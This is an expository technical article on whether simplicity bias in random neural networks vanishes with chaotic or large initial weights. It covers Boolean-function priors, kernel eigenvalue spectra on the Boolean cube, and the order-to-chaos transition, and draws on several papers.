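# Does simplicity bias vanish in neural networks with large or chaotic initial weights, and what does that show about generalization?

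## Random networks as probability distributions over Boolean functions

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable parameters, its weights and biases, and training adjusts them until the formula reproduces a set of labelled examples. Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than examples, so a vast number of parameter settings fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Classical learning theory predicts that such a network will do badly on inputs outside the training set, but in practice trained networks tend to generalize, meaning they do well on those inputs. One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a network with random weights to compute simple functions far more often than typical ones. If simple functions occupy most of the parameter space, training will probably end on one of them, and for real data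 a simple function is often close to the right one.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed this explanation in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, after experiments with small random networks. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, objected that the experiments "were only done for relu networks". ReLU is one of several options for the nonlinear step inside a network. They calculated that with a different nonlinear step, greater depth and larger initial weights weaken the bias without limit, until the random function resembles white noise. Valle Pérez and Louis have since accepted that the bias weakens this way. The dispute is over whether random networks' preference for simple functions can explain why networks generalize if it appears only at some weight scales and with some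 nonlinear steps.

### Functions as tables

Much of the argument concerns Boolean functions because their possible inputs and the functions themselves can all be counted. A Boolean function of n bits assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n possible input strings, so it can be written as a table with 2^n rows. Tables that differ in even one row are different functions, so there are 2^(2^n) functions in all. There are 16 functions of two bits, including AND, OR and exclusive-or. For seven bits, the table has 128 rows and there are 2^128 functions, about 3×10^38.

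Suppose a learner sees 64 of the 128 rows. There are 2^64 functions, about 2×10^19, that agree with those rows. On any unseen row, half of these functions give 0 and half give 1, so a learner that picks one uniformly at random predicts the unseen rows no better than chance. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation of such a learner. A network that predicts the unseen rows well must therefore favour some of these functions over others.

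One can measure such a preference before training. With the network's layout fixed, one draws every weight and bias at random, runs all 128 inputs through the network, and makes a table with 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere. The prior P(f) is the probability that this procedure produces the table of f. Equivalently, P(f) is the share of parameter space, weighted by the distribution used for the draw, on which the network computes f. Without any preference, every seven-bit function would have P(f) = 2^(−128).

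### The ReLU experiment of 2018

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this procedure on a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, one output and roughly 2,000 parameters. They first checked that the network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions, so that a preference for some functions would not just reflect an inability to compute others. They then drew up to 10^10 parameter settings from Gaussian and uniform distributions of several widths and counted how often each function appeared.

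If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of any function appearing twice in 10^10 draws would be below one in 10^18, but the random networks kept producing the same functions. Ranked by frequency, the functions followed Zipf's law, with the function at rank r having probability close to 1/(r ln 2^128), which gives the most common function about one draw in ninety. If the law holds down to the last rank, P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. That is an extrapolation, since 10^10 draws can reveal only the top ten or so of those orders. Changing the distribution of the weights hardly changed the relationship between rank and probability.

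The experimenters needed a measure of complexity to describe which functions were common. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the table, but no algorithm can compute it. They used LZ complexity, an estimate based on Lempel-Ziv compression and written K(f) here. To calculate it, they listed the 128 outputs in numerical order of the inputs and cut the resulting string from left to right into words, each the shortest stretch that had not already occurred. They counted the words, did the same from right to left, and multiplied the average count by log2(128) = 7. A constant table scores 7 by convention. The function that copies the last input bit has the table 010101…, which breaks into three words (0, 1, and a remainder that only repeats what came before) and scores 21. A string without a pattern breaks into a new word every few bits and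 scores well over 100.

In a sample of 10^8 networks, every high-probability function had low LZ complexity, and the highest probability found at each level of complexity fell off roughly exponentially:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the network, not on f. With a = 1, ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about a thousand. Other complexity measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for f, gave similar results.

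Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) derived the inequality in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* for a wide class of maps that turn random inputs into outputs. An efficient code gives an output of probability P a codeword of about −log2 P bits. Anyone who knows the map can reconstruct that code, so the output has a description no longer than the codeword plus a description of the map. If the map has a short description, such as "fill in the weights and evaluate", then a frequent output must be simple.

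This argument gives an upper bound on the probability of complex functions but no lower bound on the probability of simple ones. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, add that it doesn't explain why networks have any bias at all, only why any bias must be towards simplicity. They proved that a bias exists in the simplest network, a perceptron with no hidden layer and no bias term. For n input bits, the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1. Only the all-zero function outputs 1 on no inputs, so for seven bits it has probability 1/128. They also proved that, in very wide networks, adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias towards functions that output mostly 0s or mostly 1s.

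There is also a philosophical doubt about how much the word "simple" means here. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so has some simplicity bias. On that view, presenting a prior that tracks LZ complexity as a stand-in for the universal prior of algorithmic information theory adds little. The objection doesn't dispute the measured frequencies, but it means that the prior has to be justified by how well it suits the problems people train networks on, rather than by appeal to Occam's razor.

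### The prior-based account

Valle Pérez and colleagues called the bias "the fundamental source of regularization that allows DNNs to generalize" (DNNs are deep neural networks, which have several layers). Their explanation depends on P(f) favouring simple functions and on the functions behind real data being fairly simple. They also assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds each perfectly fitting function about as often as random sampling would. SGD is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

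Given that last assumption, training acts like Bayesian updating. Let S be the training set and P(S) the total prior probability of all functions that fit it. The trained network computes a fitting function f with probability P(f)/P(S), and a non-fitting function with probability zero. A classical theorem then limits the expected error ε on new inputs. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of those examples,

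−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

The guaranteed limit on the error is lower when P(S), the total prior probability of the functions that fit the data, is higher. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, sorted into two classes, the limit was 13.4% and the true error was 2.3%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the limit was 48.5%, barely better than guessing between two classes, and the true error was 32.0%. The limits still rank the data sets correctly by difficulty.

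The assumption about SGD is the part most open to doubt. To test it, the same researchers repeatedly trained the seven-bit network on 118 of the 128 rows and compared how often training produced each function with that function's Bayesian probability. Plain SGD did not fit the data on this task, so they used variants of it. The two measures agreed closely, but much less so when the researchers computed the Bayesian probabilities with a smaller weight scale. The issue remains open, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two recent experiments with conflicting results. In one, with at most 32 training examples, networks found by random guessing generalized worse than SGD-trained ones. In the other, a physics-style estimate on larger data sets indicated that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones or better. The paper's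 own measurements, with 30 to 600 training images, suggest a way to reconcile these results, since the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew.

### Weight scales and activations

Each unit in a network layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The ReLU activation, max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the error function (erf) are smooth S-shaped curves that are nearly straight around zero and level off at −1 and +1.

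Each weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units feeding into the layer, and each bias is drawn from a Gaussian with variance σ_b². Dividing by N keeps the typical size of the weighted sum from growing with N, so σ_w measures the strength of the connections independently of width.

The effect of σ_w depends on the activation function. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive constant multiplies its output by the same constant. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight therefore never changes the sign of the final output, so the table of 0s and 1s stays the same. With bias terms, this is only approximately true. For an S-shaped activation such as tanh, small weights keep each layer close to linear, while large weights push the activation onto its flat ends, where each unit acts almost like a switch. Mingard and colleagues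 (2025) found that, on seven-bit functions, the ReLU prior barely moved as σ_w grew, while the simplicity bias of a ten-layer tanh network steadily weakened. The apparent robustness reported in 2018 was thus partly a property of ReLU, and the original experimenters could not use σ_w to weaken the simplicity bias and test whether generalization suffered.

### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

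Sampling 10^10 networks shows only the most probable functions. Theorists study the whole distribution by letting the hidden layers become very wide, which makes the problem solvable.

For a given input x, a unit above a wide hidden layer computes a weighted sum of many small, independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem the sum is approximately Gaussian. The same holds jointly for two inputs x and x′, or for all 128, so the outputs of one random network across the whole table are approximately a single draw from a 128-dimensional Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, and here the mean is zero by symmetry, so the covariance K(x, x′) between the outputs on each pair of inputs determines the whole distribution. This covariance function is called the conjugate kernel (a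 different K from the complexity K(f)).

Yang and Salman give the recipe for computing it. For inputs with bits coded as −1 and +1, the first layer has covariance

Σ¹(x, x′) = σ_w² (x·x′)/n + σ_b²

where (x·x′)/n equals 1 − 2h/n if the two strings differ in h bits. Each further layer with activation φ turns the covariance of the layer below into

Σˡ(x, x′) = σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²

where u and v are Gaussian variables with the covariance from the layer below and E denotes the average over them. After the last layer, Σ is the conjugate kernel. The activation, the depth, σ_w and σ_b all enter through this recursion, and the result depends on the two inputs only through the number of bits in which they differ.

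P(f) is then the probability that a Gaussian vector with this covariance has the signs that f prescribes. If the outputs on two inputs have correlation ρ, the random network classifies them differently with probability arccos(ρ)/π, which is 14% for ρ = 0.9 and 50% for ρ = 0. Nearly every random network computes a constant function when all correlations are close to 1, but as they fall to zero, all 2^128 truth tables become equally likely, so no bias remains.

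The Gaussian process approximation works well for real networks, which have finite width. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled 10^7 random ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 784 units and recorded how each labelled ten images of digits. The frequencies of the labellings very closely matched those of the Gaussian process.

### Short descriptions and low degree

LZ complexity is hard to relate to a covariance function, so Yang and Salman used a different notion of simplicity. With bits coded as ±1, a parity function multiplies together a chosen set of input bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the set. Every function on the Boolean cube is a unique weighted sum of parity functions. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). Degree is analogous to frequency because a low-degree function changes slowly as one flips input bits. A function counts as simple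 if low-degree terms approximate it well. Degree is convenient for theory because parity functions are also the eigenfunctions of every conjugate kernel on the Boolean cube.

The two notions often agree. A constant function has degree zero, a function that copies one bit has degree one, and both have very short descriptions. But the notions disagree on the parity of all n bits. A one-line program computes parity ("output whether the number of 1s is odd"), and an equally short rule generates its table, since the second half is the first half with 0s and 1s swapped. However, parity has the highest possible degree, and flipping any one input bit changes the answer.

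For wide ReLU networks, the evidence favours degree as the better guide in this case. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that, when n is large, the nearest string that a random network classifies differently from a given n-bit input is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. For strings of 10,000 bits that is about 13 flips, compared with one for a function picked uniformly at random from all Boolean functions. It follows that full parity has a probability exponentially small in n, although its description is short. With tanh, the distance grows at the same rate in n, but for some values of σ_w and σ_b it is multiplied by a factor that can shrink exponentially with the number of layers.

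A random ReLU network favours functions that are insensitive to small changes in the input, rather than short descriptions as such. These functions have short descriptions, but many other functions with short descriptions are rare. Yang and Salman knew that degree was an imperfect measure when they chose it, and they showed that the bias towards low degree can vanish, whereas the 2018 claim concerned LZ complexity. The difference does not matter in the limiting case, where the prior gives every table the same probability and so has no bias under either measure. Between that limit and the ReLU prior, a network's preference for low degree could weaken much faster than its preference for compressible tables.

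## The kernel spectrum argument that simplicity bias is not universal

Yang and Salman wanted to know whether the bias found in random ReLU networks would appear in every architecture. Testing this by sampling would take billions of draws for each combination of activation, depth and weight scale, so they calculated the answer from the eigenvalues of the conjugate kernel. These eigenvalues show how much of a wide random network's output comes from parity functions of each degree. If they are no larger for low degrees than for high ones, the network has no spectral simplicity bias.

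### Why the kernel depends only on overlap

Let the overlap c of two strings x and y be (x·y)/n, the fraction of bits on which they agree minus the fraction on which they differ. It is 1 for identical strings and −1 for opposite ones.

In the recursion for the conjugate kernel, the first layer depends on the two strings only through c. Each later layer averages over two Gaussian variables u and v, whose joint distribution is determined by their variances and covariance. All ±1 strings have the same length, so the two variances are equal and are the same for every string. The covariance is given by the layer below, so it is a function of c. After any number of layers, the kernel therefore has the form K(x, y) = Φ(c) for some function Φ.

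For erf the average has a closed form, which Yang and Salman take from Radford Neal's work of the 1990s. If the layer below has variance q and covariance p, then

E[erf(u)erf(v)] = (2/π) arcsin( p / (q + ½) )

A network with one hidden erf layer and no bias terms therefore has

Φ(c) = σ_w² (2/π) arcsin( σ_w² c / (σ_w² + ½) )

For a deeper network one feeds the result back into the same formula.

The simplification needs bits coded as −1 and +1. Valle Pérez and colleagues used 0 and 1, which gives input vectors different lengths depending on how many 1s they contain. Yang and Salman defend their coding by noting that practitioners usually centre their data before training. They also point out that 0/1 inputs are equivalent to ±1 inputs with smaller first-layer weights and an added bias, which should favour low degrees more. They found the same pattern when they repeated their experiments with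 0/1 inputs.

### Parity functions as eigenfunctions

The kernel K maps a function g to the function Kg, whose value at x is the average of K(x, y)g(y) over all strings y. An eigenfunction is a function that K only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor.

Take the parity function χ_S of a set S of bits. For given x and y, let z be the string whose i-th bit is x_i y_i, so that z has +1 where x and y agree and −1 where they differ. The overlap of x and y is then the mean of the bits of z. Since x_i² = 1, it is also true that χ_S(y) = χ_S(x)χ_S(z). As y runs through all the strings, so does z, and therefore

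(Kχ_S)(x) = χ_S(x) · E_z[ χ_S(z) Φ(mean of z) ]

The average on the right does not involve x, so it is the eigenvalue. Reordering the bits of z leaves their mean unchanged, so the eigenvalue depends on how many bits S contains and not on which ones. Every parity function of degree k has the eigenvalue

μ_k = E_z[ z₁z₂…z_k Φ((z₁ + … + z_n)/n) ]

There are 2^n parity functions, as many as there are rows in the table, so this list of eigenfunctions is complete.

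Grouping the strings by the number r of −1s they contain reduces the average to n + 1 terms:

μ_k = 2^(−n) Σ_r C_r Φ(1 − 2r/n)

Here C_r is the coefficient of t^r in (1 − t)^k (1 + t)^(n−k). Each factor (1 − t) takes a difference between values of Φ at neighbouring overlaps, and each factor (1 + t) takes a sum, so a high-degree eigenvalue is large only if Φ bends sharply. For a constant Φ, only μ_0 can be nonzero, and a linear Φ adds only μ_1. At the other extreme, if Φ is zero except at c = 1, the outputs on any two different strings are uncorrelated. Only the r = 0 term remains, and since C_0 = 1 for every k, all the eigenvalues equal Φ(1)/2^n.

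### What the eigenvalues say about a random function

In the wide limit, one can write the output of a random network as

f(x) = Σ_S √μ_|S| · ω_S · χ_S(x)

where |S| is the number of bits in S and the ω_S are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each parity function enters with a random coefficient whose variance is its eigenvalue. The number of parity functions of degree k is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), so degree k contributes C(n, k)μ_k to the total variance of the output. Yang and Salman call its share of the total the fractional variance.

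If μ_0 makes up nearly all of the total, a typical random network is a constant plus a small disturbance, and after thresholding it will often be exactly constant. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the outputs on different strings are uncorrelated and the prior is uniform, which is the white noise that Yang and Salman had in mind. Each degree's share of the variance is then proportional to its number of parity functions, and most parity functions have degrees near the middle of the range. For seven bits, degree 3 accounts for 27% of the variance and constants for less than 1%.

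The method also applies to inputs that are not Boolean. Yang and Salman prove that, in high dimension, the largest eigenvalues are nearly the same whether the inputs are ±1 strings, points spread evenly over a sphere, or Gaussian vectors. In all three cases n^k μ_k tends to the k-th derivative of Φ at zero. In their numerical check, the eigenvalues up to degree 5 were already very close at 128 dimensions. The sampling experiment cannot be extended in this way, because there are uncountably many functions on a sphere and a random network would never produce the same one twice.

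### A worked example with three bits

Three bits are enough to show how weight size and depth act on the spectrum. The possible overlaps are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. Suppose the activation is erf and there are no bias terms. Since erf(−z) = −erf(z), flipping every input bit flips the sign of the output, which makes Φ an odd function: Φ(−c) = −Φ(c). The eigenvalue formula then gives μ_0 = μ_2 = 0 and

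μ_1 = (Φ(1) + Φ(1/3))/4

μ_3 = (Φ(1) − 3Φ(1/3))/4

The ratio μ_3/μ_1 measures how flat the spectrum is. It is 0 if Φ is a straight line and 1 if Φ(1/3) = 0.

For one hidden layer at σ_w² = 1, the formula for Φ uses arcsin(0.667) = 0.730 and arcsin(0.222) = 0.224. The common factor σ_w²(2/π) cancels, so the ratio is (0.730 − 0.672)/(0.730 + 0.224), or about 0.06. At σ_w² = 4 it is 0.14. As σ_w grows without limit, the two arcsines approach arcsin(1) = 1.571 and arcsin(1/3) = 0.340, and the ratio approaches its upper bound of 0.29. Very large weights make each hidden unit's output nearly binary, but two strings that agree on two of their three bits still tend to produce the same output from a given unit.

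A second hidden layer raises the limit to 0.51, a third to 0.67 and a fourth to 0.79, because each layer weakens the correlation between different strings. Large weights therefore flatten the spectrum completely only when the network is also deep.

With three bits one can also follow the effect through to the prior itself. Only 16 of the 256 Boolean functions of three bits are odd, meaning that opposite inputs get opposite outputs. Six of them copy or negate a single bit. Eight are the majority vote, with or without some of its inputs negated, and the last two are the parity of all three bits and its negation. Integrating the Gaussian distribution over the matching sign patterns gives the probability of each function:

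| Erf network without bias terms | μ_3/μ_1 | Each single-bit function | Each majority function | Each full parity function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights near zero | 0 | 10.8% | 4.4% | 0% |
| One hidden layer, unlimited weights | 0.29 | 8.5% | 5.7% | 1.6% |
| Two hidden layers, unlimited weights | 0.51 | 7.5% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Equal eigenvalues | 1 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% |

With weights near zero, the network is effectively linear and cannot compute full parity. With one hidden layer and unlimited weights, a single-bit function is still about five times as likely as full parity. This advantage disappears only in the last row.

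### The sampling experiment and the spectra behind it

Yang and Salman repeated the 2018 experiment with the same network layout but only 10^4 draws for each combination of activation, weight variance and bias variance. With ReLU, a single function accounted for more than 10% of the draws. With erf, functions repeated less often as σ_w² increased, and at σ_w² = 4 no function appeared more than once.

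They then computed the spectra of the corresponding infinitely wide networks. For ReLU with σ_w² = σ_b² = 2, the constant function accounts for more than 80% of the variance. This follows from the recursion, which gives a correlation of about 0.83 between the outputs after two hidden layers even for two strings with zero overlap, so most of the output is common to all inputs. A random function with that much of its variance in the constant term will often have the same sign on all 128 strings.

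For erf without bias terms, the even-degree eigenvalues vanish, as in the three-bit example, and degree 1 accounts for most of the variance. Yang and Salman use this to explain why erf networks produce the same function less often than ReLU networks, even where the erf spectra are steep. Only one parity function is constant, but seven have degree 1, and random mixtures of those seven seldom coincide. As σ_w² rises, the variance spreads to higher degrees. For a network with 32 layers and σ_w² = 4, all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

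### Uniform over odd functions

The 32-layer network's nonzero eigenvalues are equal, but its even-degree eigenvalues are zero, so its distribution is not uniform over all 2^128 functions. Without bias terms, every layer of an erf network is an odd function of its input, so f(−x) = −f(x) whatever the weights. The 128 strings form 64 opposite pairs, and the output on one member of a pair determines the output on the other. This leaves 2^64 odd functions, about 2×10^19, and all other functions have probability zero.

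In an appendix to their 2019 paper on perceptrons, Mingard and colleagues reply to Yang and Salman and explain why the odd functions are then equally likely. The correlation between opposite strings starts at −1 and stays there through every layer, while the correlation between any other two different strings goes to zero. If we take one string from each opposite pair, the 64 outputs are independent Gaussians with mean zero, so changing the sign of any one of them doesn't change their joint distribution. Such sign changes can turn any pattern of signs into any other, so all 2^64 patterns have the same probability.

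A learner with this prior can still infer the label of −x from the label of x. Suppose the true function is odd and the learner sees 64 of the 128 rows, chosen at random. For about half of the unseen rows, the opposite row is in the training set, and the learner gets those right. It guesses on the rest, so its accuracy on unseen rows is about 75%, compared with 50% for a learner that is uniform over all functions. This improvement comes from a symmetry that happens to match the target and requires no preference for simple functions.

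The same constraint is harmful if the target lacks the symmetry. A random training set of 64 rows contains about 16 complete opposite pairs. A constant target gives both members of each pair the same label, which no network of this kind can reproduce. Constant functions have the lowest LZ complexity, but they have probability zero here at every weight scale, including small ones. Part of the contrast between ReLU networks and erf networks without bias terms therefore comes from the symmetry, which removes the functions that dominate the ReLU prior. Comparing erf networks with different σ_w² gives cleaner evidence for an effect of weight size, because they all have the same symmetry.

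### The ordering that always holds

Yang and Salman also proved that a weak form of simplicity bias is universal. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, for every fully connected network of the kind described here, the eigenvalues on the Boolean cube satisfy

μ_0 ≥ μ_2 ≥ μ_4 ≥ … and μ_1 ≥ μ_3 ≥ μ_5 ≥ …

The result covers both the conjugate kernel and the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a very wide network changes in training.

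The proof starts from the fact that Φ is a power series in c with no negative coefficients. The first layer gives σ_b² + σ_w²c, which has that form, and each further layer preserves it. It is then enough to check the ordering for each power c^r, because a sum of non-increasing sequences is also non-increasing.

Imag­ine n switches that all start off. We pick a switch at random and flip it, and do this r times. For a single power, the eigenvalue of χ_S is the probability that exactly the switches in S end up on. The number of switches left on is even if r is even and odd if r is odd, which is why the even and odd degrees form separate sequences. Within each sequence, a particular set of k switches is at least as likely to be the set left on as a particular set of k + 2, because every switch starts off.

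The theorem rules out a reversed ordering, in which a parity function of degree 5 would have more variance than one of degree 3. But its inequalities are not strict, so a flat spectrum satisfies all of them and the theorem is compatible with a uniform prior. It also does not compare even degrees with odd ones. In erf networks without bias terms, μ_1 exceeds μ_0, which is zero. The theorem does not imply that low degrees carry most of the variance, either. Seven bits have 35 parity functions of degree 3 and only seven of degree 1, so degree 3 can carry more variance in total even if each function has less. Yang and Salman describe the result as a very weak sense of simplicity bias.

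### How much the absence of repeats can show

Although repeated functions in the sampling experiment are strong evidence of bias, 10^4 draws without a repeat only weakly support uniformity.

Ten thousand draws are too few to distinguish a prior spread over all 2^64 odd functions from one confined to a billion of them, which is less than one in 10^10. The draws contain about 5×10^7 pairs, so if they were uniform over M functions, the expected number of matching pairs would be 5×10^7/M. For M equal to a billion, that is 0.05, which gives a 95% chance of seeing no repeat. The experiment could also miss a strong bias toward a single function. A function with probability 10^(−5) would be about 10^14 times as likely as under a uniform draw from the odd functions, but it would have only about a 0.5% chance of turning up twice.

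The spectrum of the two-layer erf network at σ_w² = 4 confirms that the missing repeats did not come from a uniform prior. Putting seven bits and σ_b = 0 into the formulas above gives these shares of the variance:

| Degree | Parity functions | Two hidden layers, σ_w² = 4 | Flat spectrum on odd degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 76.5% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 35 | 19.2% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 21 | 4.1% | 32.8% |
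| 7 | 1 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

Each degree-1 parity function has about 20 times the variance of each degree-3 parity function and almost 90 times the variance of the full parity function. This network has a considerable simplicity bias by the spectral measure, although none of its 10^4 samples repeated.

The claim that the bias can vanish therefore rests on the calculation for deep networks, which supports it well. In the 32-layer network at σ_w² = 4, the recursion reduces the correlation between strings that differ in one of seven bits from 5/7 to about 0.004. With correlations that small, a function that copies one input bit is only two or three times as likely as under a uniform draw from the odd functions. For ReLU, by comparison, the 2018 rank plot suggested that the probabilities of functions span 39 orders of magnitude.

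The calculation assumes infinite width, and it requires very small correlations because a truth table has many rows. Suppose the outputs on all 128 strings had a correlation of just 0.01 with one another. Any two outputs would look independent in an ordinary test, but the small correlations across all 8,128 pairs would add up, making the constant function several trillion times as likely as under a uniform prior.

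Measurements on finite networks fit this picture. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew 10^8 random tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units. At σ_w = 8, four times the scale at which Yang and Salman's samples stopped repeating, they estimated that the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. Even so, each of these functions would turn up only about once in 3×10^13 draws.

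## How depth and large weights push the prior towards uniform

The spectrum of Yang and Salman's 32-layer erf network is flat because each layer weakens the correlation between different input strings. With other weight and bias scales, each layer makes different strings more alike. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, found the boundary between these two behaviours by following pairs of inputs through a very wide random network. They call a network ordered if inputs become more alike and chaotic if similar inputs drift apart. A deep ordered network gives nearly every input the same output, so its prior concentrates on constant functions. In a deep chaotic network, the outputs for different inputs become almost unrelated, and the prior approaches uniform.

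### The correlation map

Let q be the variance of the weighted sums that an input produces in some layer. The next layer turns q into σ_w² E[φ(√q z)²] + σ_b², where z is a standard Gaussian variable. With tanh or erf, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, q settles at a fixed value q*, often within about four layers. From then on only the correlation ρ between two inputs still changes:

ρ_next = ( σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b² ) / q*

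Here u and v are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation ρ.

Identical inputs stay identical, so ρ = 1 is always a fixed point of this map. The slope of the map at that point determines whether nearby values move towards it. A small increase in the covariance of u and v raises E[φ(u)φ(v)] by that increase times E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], where φ′ is the slope of the activation. At ρ = 1 the variables u and v coincide, so the slope of the map is

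χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

If two inputs have correlation 1 − ε, the next layer changes it to about 1 − χε. The network is ordered if χ < 1, where the gap from 1 shrinks, and chaotic if χ > 1, where the gap grows.

Without bias terms, small weights shrink the signal layer by layer until q* = 0, where χ = σ_w² φ′(0)². The boundary is where this χ equals 1. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so its boundary is σ_w² = 1. The slope of erf at zero is 2/√π, so its boundary is σ_w² = π/4, or about 0.79. Yang and Salman's deep network uses σ_w² = 4, about five times the erf boundary.

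Bias terms make the network less chaotic. They raise q*, which moves more units onto the flat ends of the activation, where φ′ is small. For erf, χ = 4σ_w² / (π√(1 + 4q*)). At σ_w² = 4 without biases, q* is 2.51 and χ is 1.53. Raising σ_b² to about 3.2 lowers χ to 1.

### One ordered and one chaotic network

The table shows the correlations layer by layer, computed with the closed formula for erf, for two pairs of seven-bit strings with bits coded as ±1. The ordered network has σ_w² = σ_b² = 1, which gives χ = 0.48. The chaotic network has σ_w² = 4 and no biases.

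| Layer | Ordered, one bit differs | Ordered, three bits differ | Chaotic, one bit differs | Chaotic, three bits differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.571 | 0.714 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.931 | 0.819 | 0.628 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.555 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.424 | 0.070 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 | 0.195 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

If the output is the weighted sum in layer 10, the ordered network classifies the two most similar strings differently in about 0.6% of draws. The chaotic network does so in 44% of draws at layer 10 and 49% at layer 20.

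In the chaotic network, correlations fall towards a second fixed point at ρ = 0. The slope of the map there is 2σ_w² / (π(q* + ½)), or 0.846, so each layer removes about 15% of a small correlation. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) that correlations generally approach their final value exponentially. They measure the speed by a depth scale, the number of layers over which the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of e. The depth scale is about six layers here and becomes infinite at the boundary between order and chaos.

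Larger weights speed up the decay only to a point. As σ_w grows, the slope at zero falls towards 2/π, or about 0.64, so each layer removes at most about a third of a small correlation, however large the weights are.

Poole and colleagues regarded chaos as an advantage. They fed a circle of inputs into random tanh networks and found that, in the chaotic regime, the circle's image becomes a tangled curve whose length grows exponentially with depth. A network with one hidden layer can stretch the circle only in proportion to the square root of its width. They concluded that deep chaotic networks can express functions that shallow ones cannot compute efficiently. In the prior-based account, the same property is a handicap, because a random network that separates similar inputs has little tendency to give them the same label.

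### The proof that the limiting prior is uniform

In a supplement to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues use the vanishing correlations to derive a result about P(f). Their proof considers a tanh network and any m different inputs, with m = 128 for the full seven-bit table.

They first let the hidden layers become infinitely wide, so that the m outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and some covariance matrix K. Then they let the number of layers go to infinity. Every diagonal entry of K becomes q*, and every other entry becomes q* times the correlation at the stable fixed point. Finally they let σ_w go to infinity with σ_b held constant, which sends that correlation to zero. K is now q* times the identity matrix, so the outputs are independent. Each is positive with probability one half, and any particular pattern of m signs has probability

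P(f) = 2^(−m)

Every function on those inputs is equally likely, including the constant ones.

### What the proof needs

The last step, in which σ_w goes to infinity, is necessary only if the network has bias terms. A bias adds the same random number to a unit's weighted sum for every input, so it keeps all inputs slightly correlated at any depth. According to the map, the remaining correlation is about 2.75 σ_b²/σ_w² for large σ_w. This must be very small for the prior to be close to uniform. For example, to bring the probability of a constant function of seven bits within a factor of two of its uniform value, σ_w must be nearly 150 times σ_b. The supplement's example of a chaotic network, with σ_w = 2.5 and σ_b = 0.0005, easily satisfies this.

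When σ_b is exactly zero, any σ_w above the boundary sends the correlations of most pairs of inputs to zero. The exceptions depend on how the inputs are coded. With ±1 inputs, opposite strings keep a correlation of −1, so the limit is uniform over odd functions only. With 0/1 inputs, no two strings are opposite, but the all-zero string produces a weighted sum of exactly zero in every layer, so every network outputs 0 for it. This halves the number of possible functions to 2^127, and the limit is uniform over them.

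Tiny biases remove both exceptions, but only over many layers. In the example with σ_b = 0.0005, opposite ±1 strings would stay almost perfectly anticorrelated for some thirty layers before the biases decorrelated them. A prior uniform over all 2^128 functions therefore needs biases large enough to break the symmetry at the given depth but small enough to leave almost no correlation.

The assumption of infinite width is harder to assess. In a finite-width network, the factor by which a layer stretches the distance between two similar inputs is random, and χ is only its approximate average. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) shows that this randomness favours order. If each layer multiplies the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks stays constant, but the distance shrinks in a typical network, where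 two layers multiply its square by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The average stretch must therefore exceed 1 before a typical network becomes chaotic. For tanh without biases, the boundary between order and chaos moves from σ_w² = 1 to about 1.31 at width 64 and 1.13 at width 256. This correction is too small to affect the claim that the simplicity bias vanishes, since the relevant experiments use σ_w² of 4 or more.

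A different effect of finite width could matter more. In any one network, the correlation between two inputs typically differs from its infinite-width value by roughly one over the square root of the width. At width 40 that is about 0.16, while the infinite-width calculation for the 32-layer network gives correlations of 0.004. These deviations can have either sign, so they may largely cancel in an average over networks, but the proof does not cover them. The proof is compatible with the strong bias that remains in ten-layer tanh networks of width 40 at σ_w = 8.

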